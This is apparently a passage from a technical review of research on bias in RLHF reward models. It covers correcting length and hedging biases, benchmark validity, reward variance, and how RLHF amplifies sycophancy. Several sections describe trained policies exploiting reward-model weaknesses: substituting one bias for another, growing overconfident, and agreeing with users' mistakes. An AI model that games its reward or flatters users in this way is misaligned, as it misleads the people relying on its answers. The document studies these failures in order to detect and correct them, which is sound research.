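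$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the model's last step is a weighted sum of the activations with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the score changes by

$$r_{\text{new}} - r = -(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

The first factor is how strongly the model rewards the direction, and the second is how far the response lies along it. If right and wrong answers also differ along this direction, removing it will lower accuracy. The method therefore tests whether the model can lose the bias without losing accuracy.

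| Reward model | Concise accuracy before | Concise accuracy after | Length gap before | Length gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

Concise accuracy changed by less than a point in the four models with real ability on these problems, and the length gap shrank by about three quarters in three of them. Most of the penalty these three place on verbose answers was therefore separable from whatever they use to recognise a correct solution. Skywork-Llama-8B kept most of its gap, so a single direction captures less of its bias.

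The same method nearly eliminated the average hedging penalty, which fell from 23.1 to 1.8 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 27.1 to 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Before the change, the four newer models preferred the plain right answer on GSM8K-MC almost always, and this saturation made it impossible to compare questions they had ranked correctly with questions they had ranked wrongly. Afterward, their preference varied enough to make that comparison. The table shows how much stronger the preference for the plain answer was on the correctly ranked questions.

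| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (points) | MMLU (points) | PlausibleQA (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 21.8 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 22.2 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 12.8 | 19.9 | 39.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26.1 | 34.5 | 63.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 9.1 | 31.7 | 51.2 |

Fein and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the corrected models hedge according to what they know. The PlausibleQA results support this. All four newer models' differences there are well above DeBERTa's, and DeBERTa should show no real difference because it ranks answers at about chance. On GSM8K-MC, two of the four models' differences are below DeBERTa's and the other two are barely above it. Those differences could come entirely from the artefact described earlier, in which both comparisons use the same plain answer's score.

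Removal can also destroy useful information. In the test that appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Allen Institute's model. Subtracting only half of the component kept Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35 and raised the Allen Institute's model to 0.33. For these two models, the directions contained both a general preference for confident statements and some information about when confidence was justified. A researcher who tunes the removal strength for each model needs to use questions separate from the evaluation set, or the best setting will look better than it is.

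### Whether a five-point margin is strict enough

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues compared accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after each removal. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they removed the length direction.

Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check that accuracy hadn't dropped too far, because an ordinary test can find no significant difference just because the sample is small or noisy. The non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as a chosen margin and checks whether the data rule that out. They set the margin at five percentage points because the scores of the top five models on the leaderboard span about that much. Every removal passed the test at that margin.

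A loss of 4.9 points is inside the margin, yet it would drop the leader below fifth place on the scores that Malik and colleagues published, which is a reason to choose a smaller margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice and sets it at two points. It also requires researchers to fix the margin before they see the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed versions of programming models, uses three points because the smallest gain from a larger model in its comparison was 5.2 points.

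Some of the results would fail these stricter tests. Removing the length direction lowered the Allen Institute model's score from 79.8% to 77.9%. The reported significance level, between 0.001 and 0.01, implies a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is then at least 3.5 points, so the result would pass a test that allows a five-point loss but fail one that allows three or two. The scores of the two strongest Skywork models hardly changed. Skywork-Qwen-8B stayed at 85.4%, and Skywork-Llama-8B went from 89.4% to 89.5%.

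DeBERTa again needs separate treatment because it scores 26.4% on a benchmark where guessing gets about 25%. A five-point loss would put it clearly below chance, so it can hardly fail the test and shouldn't count towards the average. The average for the other four models falls from 81.1% to about 80.5%.

Whether a stricter margin is feasible depends on how many verdicts the removal changes. For an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is zero, the test needs about

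$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,c}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $c$ is the share of questions whose outcome changes in either direction and $\delta$ is the margin as a fraction. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions, which is enough for a two-point margin if no more than about 12% of the outcomes change. For a one-point margin, the limit is 3%.

Changed outcomes are worth reporting separately from average accuracy, because gains and losses cancel in the average. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the median share of changed answers was about five times the median net change in accuracy. A reward model could likewise keep its accuracy after a correction and still judge many individual questions differently.

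Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the scale of a model's rewards. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B barely changed its accuracy on RewardBench 2 (85.4% before, 86.0% after), but reduced the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 to 7.6 points. If all the gaps shrank in this proportion, the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting policy would be about 40% larger relative to the reward, and training would change the policy less.

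### Where removal fails

The method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues built a direction from responses that accept the user's suggested answer and responses that reject it. The table shows four of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. "Gives in" means the same as in the previous section, and "accepts help" means the user's right answer corrected a wrong ranking.

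| Reward model and dataset | Gives in, before | Gives in, after | Accepts help, before | Accepts help, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, PlausibleQA | 19.5% | 15.3% | 36.9% | 20.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K-MC | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

Giving in became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, but accepting help also became less common in 18. Fein and colleagues conclude that one direction carries both harmful and useful agreement.

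How often the models still give in is stronger evidence of failure than the loss of help, since a reward model that ignored users altogether would never accept help either. If the removal had made the models ignore the suggestion, both rates would be near zero. But the Allen Institute's model still gives in on more than a third of the MMLU questions, and on arithmetic it gives in more often than before the removal.

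A second experiment by Fein and colleagues fits this account. They trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of activations, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating long answers from short ones, and the second scored 0.51 to 0.77. Even the first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one. The two tasks aren't equivalent, because telling a right user from a wrong one requires knowing the answer, whereas length is visible in the text. The result therefore explains why a single correction can't reduce harmful agreement without also affecting helpful agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement has an unusually complex representation.

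Other kinds of reward model may be easier to correct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that grades responses on a list of named qualities and adds up the weighted grades, so a developer can penalize flattery directly. With larger penalties, models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This held for three models and for types of text not in the training data. A rating of a text has no answer key, though, so the test can't show whether the penalty would also make a model reject a user who is right.

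### When correcting one bias creates another problem

All these checks use fixed responses. Training a policy on the corrected scores produces new responses, and the policy may start to exploit a different weakness of the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' paper, tests this with the length penalty mentioned in the first section.

The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options.

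| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy close to those of the original model, so the penalty caused the damage. A multiple-choice test alone would not have detected it. The proposed explanation is that hedges use tokens and reward models already score them lower, so a policy trained to be brief drops them and sounds more certain.

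The experiment supports the warning better than it supports this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges that it did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence. The strongest penalty also had very uneven effects, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. The study used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

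The paper also has a mathematical argument for why benchmark scores can't predict such outcomes. In its simplest form, responses have three features: length, one other irrelevant feature such as confidence, and true quality. The flawed reward adds up all three, and the correction removes length. If the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the correction changes the trained policy's average on feature $j$ by

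$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{1j}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is the covariance between length and feature $j$ in the starting policy's responses, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on drifting. The table sets $\beta$ to 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
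| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence shifts and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The correction goes too far |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so every benchmark score is also the same. Only the starting policy differs. The argument proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. A companion theorem shows that one can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true quality and every listed irrelevant feature in the policy's responses, with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because those quantities define the outcomes.

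A published method for correcting length bias shows how results on a fixed test can differ from results in actual use. The method estimates the average effect of length on the score and subtracts it. When responses were pooled across many prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation changed from +0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for longer responses became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

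When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, this correction lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction instead lowered it only to 71.3%. Fein and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy over all five models from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain comes from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

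In the comparison across models, OffsetBias-8B may be a case of the same problem. Ghazaryan and Dönmez included this model, whose developers trained it on data designed to counteract biases. It avoided racial and religious stereotypes more strongly than the other high-scoring models, and it did not consistently prefer either gender across occupations. Yet it scored an irrelevant sentence above a fitting but stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. This result may also depend on the prompt's wording, because InternLM2-7B showed a milder form of the fault until the prompt asked for a continuation, and the test with that better prompt did not include OffsetBias-8B.

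*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. Seventeen of them measured the quality of the resulting policy's output in some way, or had it measured in a later re-test. Five of these showed a loss in at least one setting. The other twelve reported an improvement but did not report results for a stated list of other biases. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in the policy's responses, using two or more starting policies from different families. A result that shows no shift would still apply only to the features tracked.

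## Whether the results carry over to open-ended use

Fein and colleagues ran most of their tests on short answers they had written from templates. In practice, a reward model scores whole responses written by a policy, and many prompts, such as a request for a cover letter, have no single right answer. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from checkable tasks and that they did not train a policy with any of the five reward models. A bias gap measured on MMLU could therefore shrink, grow or change direction in a chatbot.

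### The same reward models in best-of-16 and in training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a policy does with a given reward model. In the best-of-16 experiment from the first section, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote the responses for seven tasks. Across 113 reward models, the average result of each model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its benchmark score.

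The team had also tried stronger policies, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that a reward model's choice hardly mattered. A best-of-N test can saturate just as a benchmark can, so it needs a policy that succeeds only part of the time.

They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tasks. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1.

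| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on Tulu, Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

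In the top row, a benchmark gap of almost 19 points made no visible difference to the trained policy. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks in best-of-16 sampling, yet the policies trained with them gained at most 2.3 points.

Over all 17 runs, benchmark scores and PPO results correlate at about 0.72. Without the three models trained on reversed labels, that correlation is about −0.72, while benchmark scores for the same 14 models correlate with best-of-16 results at about 0.66. The negative correlation depends on which models the team included, so it isn't a general rule. But it shows that a benchmark can identify very bad reward models and still rank the decent ones wrongly for training.

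Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the policy and the model underlying the reward model. One comparison supports this well. With the same preference data and training settings, a Llama-based reward model gave a result of 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones gave 59.5 and 60.3. The mismatched models are closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model. The team tested only reward models that tokenize text the same way as the policy, so the effect of a more distant mismatch, such as a Qwen-based reward model, is unknown.

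The Tulu policy also wrote the best-of-16 responses, and the Llama-based models chose among them better than the other 14 models did. So the Llama-based models can evidently rank what the policy writes at the start of training. The problem probably comes from how far apart they score its responses, or from responses that the policy writes only later in training.

Six of the seven best-of-16 tasks have checkable answers, so these experiments mainly test a change in how the reward model is used and are weaker evidence about open-ended text.

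### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to write. Their measure is the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

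Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to prompt $x$, sampled independently from the policy $\pi$. The variance is half the average squared difference between their scores.

A policy with only two possible answers shows why this matters. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability $p$, and training adjusts the log-odds of $p$. The expected reward then rises with a slope of

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$$

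When the policy gives the right answer half the time ($p$ = 50%), scores of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one give a slope of 0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give a slope of 0.0025, so learning starts 100 times more slowly, although both reward models rank the answers perfectly. The slope is also small when the policy rarely gives the right answer. At $p$ = 1%, even scores of 1 and 0 give a slope of just 0.01.

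For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount. The limit scales as the variance of the reward model's scores to the power of −1/3, so it is ten times higher when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing variances between reward models requires a common scale.

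To test the theory, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward because human ratings would have been expensive. They trained five reward models on preference pairs, varying the share that came from the policy itself from 0 to 100%, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

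| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

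With six models, only correlations beyond about ±0.81 are significant at the 5% level, so the two negative correlations could be due to chance. They also depend on the compressed model, which the team built to demonstrate the effect. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The proof and the compressed model are stronger evidence than the correlations.

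The advantage of high variance is also limited to the early stages of training. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall as the policy exploits the model's errors. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. This difference between training and best-of-N would fit the results of Malik and colleagues, but confirming it would require measuring the reward variance of the Llama-based models.

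A benchmark built on other models' responses may not show how well a reward model judges the policy's own responses. In the last two columns of the table, accuracy on other models' responses rose from 63.0% to 76.2%, while accuracy on the policy's own responses fell from 66.0% to 58.7%. Multiple-choice questions resemble training even less, because the policy may never write any of the listed wrong answers.

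When a bias correction shrinks a reward model's scores, as described in the previous section, it also lowers reward variance. In the most extreme case, removing the hedging direction cut one Skywork model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points. If its scores for a policy's own responses shrank in the same proportion, the reward variance would fall by a factor of about 15. Rescaling would undo a uniform shrinkage, so anyone who trains a policy to test a correction should first put the original and corrected scores on the same scale.

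### Errors that matter little in training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which scoring errors affect a simplified policy. An error has little effect if the policy almost never writes the misscored response. It is also usually harmless if the response's score is below the policy's average, because such a response tends to lose probability anyway. Some errors even help when a policy is more likely to write mediocre responses than excellent ones, because scoring the mediocre ones too low can stop the policy from settling on them.

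By this reasoning, the harm from penalizing correct but hedged answers depends on how often the policy hedges, which a templated test can't measure. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting a reward model's ranking errors by their expected harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but it was sometimes still a weak predictor.

Matching the benchmark to the intended use can improve prediction much more. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a Tulu policy with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences,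 also reports that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. It criticises earlier studies, including the one by Malik and colleagues, for judging success by indirect measures such as question-answering scores.

A weak correlation can also come from the choice of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons. The correlation between their accuracy and RLHF results was only 0.22 to 0.38, but it rose to 0.947 on HelpSteer3 data when the score also depended on a check of the reasons. However, the models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73 and 76%, and a range this narrow would weaken the correlation even if accuracy affected RLHF results.

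### Length and hedging in open-ended responses

Fein and colleagues tested their length correction on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests for which a language-model judge compares responses. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 requests, and each reward model picked one response per request before the correction and one after. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the pick made after the correction, adjusted for length.

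| Reward model | Correlation of score and length, before | After | Win rate of the new picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% |

The new picks won more often for four of the five models, though the gain was under two points for the three Skywork models. For the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, the scores depended less on length, but the new picks did significantly worse with the judge. On GSM8K, where answers are graded on correctness, the same method clearly improved only DeBERTa's picks.

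These results suggest that the method can work on open-ended text, but they don't show that a length bias measured on GSM8K carries over. Fein and colleagues built a new length direction for AlpacaEval from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other requests. The three Skywork models penalised padded GSM8K solutions but slightly favoured longer AlpacaEval responses. Only DeBERTa and the Allen Institute's model had a length bias of the same sign on both benchmarks.

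Fein and colleagues applied the GSM8K direction to RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute's model. They interpret the rise as the intended effect, since the correction removes a penalty on long answers. But this model already gave longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, so the correction strengthened an existing tendency. Longer responses may be better on that benchmark, in which case a correlation of zero would be the wrong target.

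The hedging direction carried over more clearly. On RewardBench 2, removing it changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. On a 1-to-10 scale of expressed uncertainty, GPT-5.1 gave the newly preferred responses an average of 3.3 and the others 2.4. The ratings can't show whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

Some biases show up only in longer text. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.37. All five reward models had their highest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They may all be rewarding that model's style, but responses typical of it may also have been better. The test can't separate these explanations because there is no right answer to hold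 fixed.

### From a reward gap to a policy that agrees

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* connects a bias in the scores to a change in a policy's behaviour. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the starting policy agrees with it with probability $p$. If training applies only light pressure, that probability changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})}{\beta}$$

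where the $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for responses that agree with the user and for responses that correct the mistake, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty on drifting. With $p$ = 30%, a reward gap of 0.5 and $\beta$ = 1, agreement rises by about 10 points. If the policy agrees only 1% of the time, it rises by about half a point. The same reward model can therefore do much more damage to one policy than to another.

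Under stronger selection pressure, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the averages. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with the user and all of these score 1. Of the responses that correct the user, a tenth score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing responses score higher on average (1 compared with 0.3), and best-of-2 sampling returns one 70% of the time. Best-of-64 does so only about 4% of the time, because the 64 responses almost always include a correction that scores 3. Testing best-of-N at a single value of N could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong for other values.

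In the paper's experiments, the user asks a question from a set such as TriviaQA or TruthfulQA and adds a mistaken suggestion or an objection ("Are you sure?"). A language model wrote the agreeing and correcting responses from the previous section under two sets of instructions. Three public reward models scored them, and the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

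The next experiment sorted the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement, then ran best-of-N with a different policy. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others. The gaps measured on one model's responses thus predicted the direction of change for another model, which is better evidence that the results carry over than a correlation between benchmark scores.

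There is less evidence on training. A PPO-trained version of the policy agreed with mistakes more often than the original, but this result comes from a single public checkpoint, with no comparison run on a corrected reward. The three reward models have between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the paper notes that deployed systems often use much larger ones. The two sets of instructions may also have produced differences in warmth or length, which the experiment did not control for.

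### Combining controlled and open-ended tests

The main argument for controlled tasks is that they can identify a cause. If only a hedge changes and the reward model switches to a wrong answer, the hedge caused the switch, and the switch was a mistake. Open-ended tests can rarely establish what caused a change or whether it was a mistake. When the Allen Institute model's win rate fell to 46.2%, for example, its picks may have become worse, or the judge may have preferred a style that the correction removed.

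The opposing argument is that a cause of bias identified on artificial answers may be irrelevant to what a policy writes. The PPO results and the work on reward variance support this, as does the proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of responses can certify a correction. Many important uses also have no answer key, so research limited to checkable tasks could miss biases such as the preference for a familiar style.

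Questions with known answers and responses in the policy's own words offer a middle course. A study could combine the two approaches in four steps:

1. As in PPE Correctness, choose questions by the policies' success rate: those that two policies from different model families each get right in 10 to 90% of attempts. Collect 64 free-form responses from each policy.
2. Change one feature in some of the right and wrong responses, and make a neutral edit as a control. Record accuracy, reward margins and reward variance, then write down which change in the policies' behaviour they predict.
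3. On new questions, run best-of-N at several values of N with the original and the corrected reward model, followed by short training runs. Track correctness, length, hedging and agreement with the user in the resulting responses.
4. Repeat the third step on open-ended requests from real users. Count the same features, and have people compare a sample of the responses without knowing which reward model produced them.

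The best-of-N test needs only about 630 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, if the correction changes whether the selected response is right on 20% of questions. The effect on training is harder to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* used four runs per setting, which left a wide margin of error under the strongest penalty, so a study would need more runs or a milder correction.

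Testing the predictions on checkable questions before open-ended requests helps to explain a failure. If the predictions fail on the checkable questions, the edited responses were probably a poor substitute for what the policies write under selection or training. If they hold there but fail on the open-ended requests, the kind of task is the more likely reason, because the policies, reward models and methods are the same.
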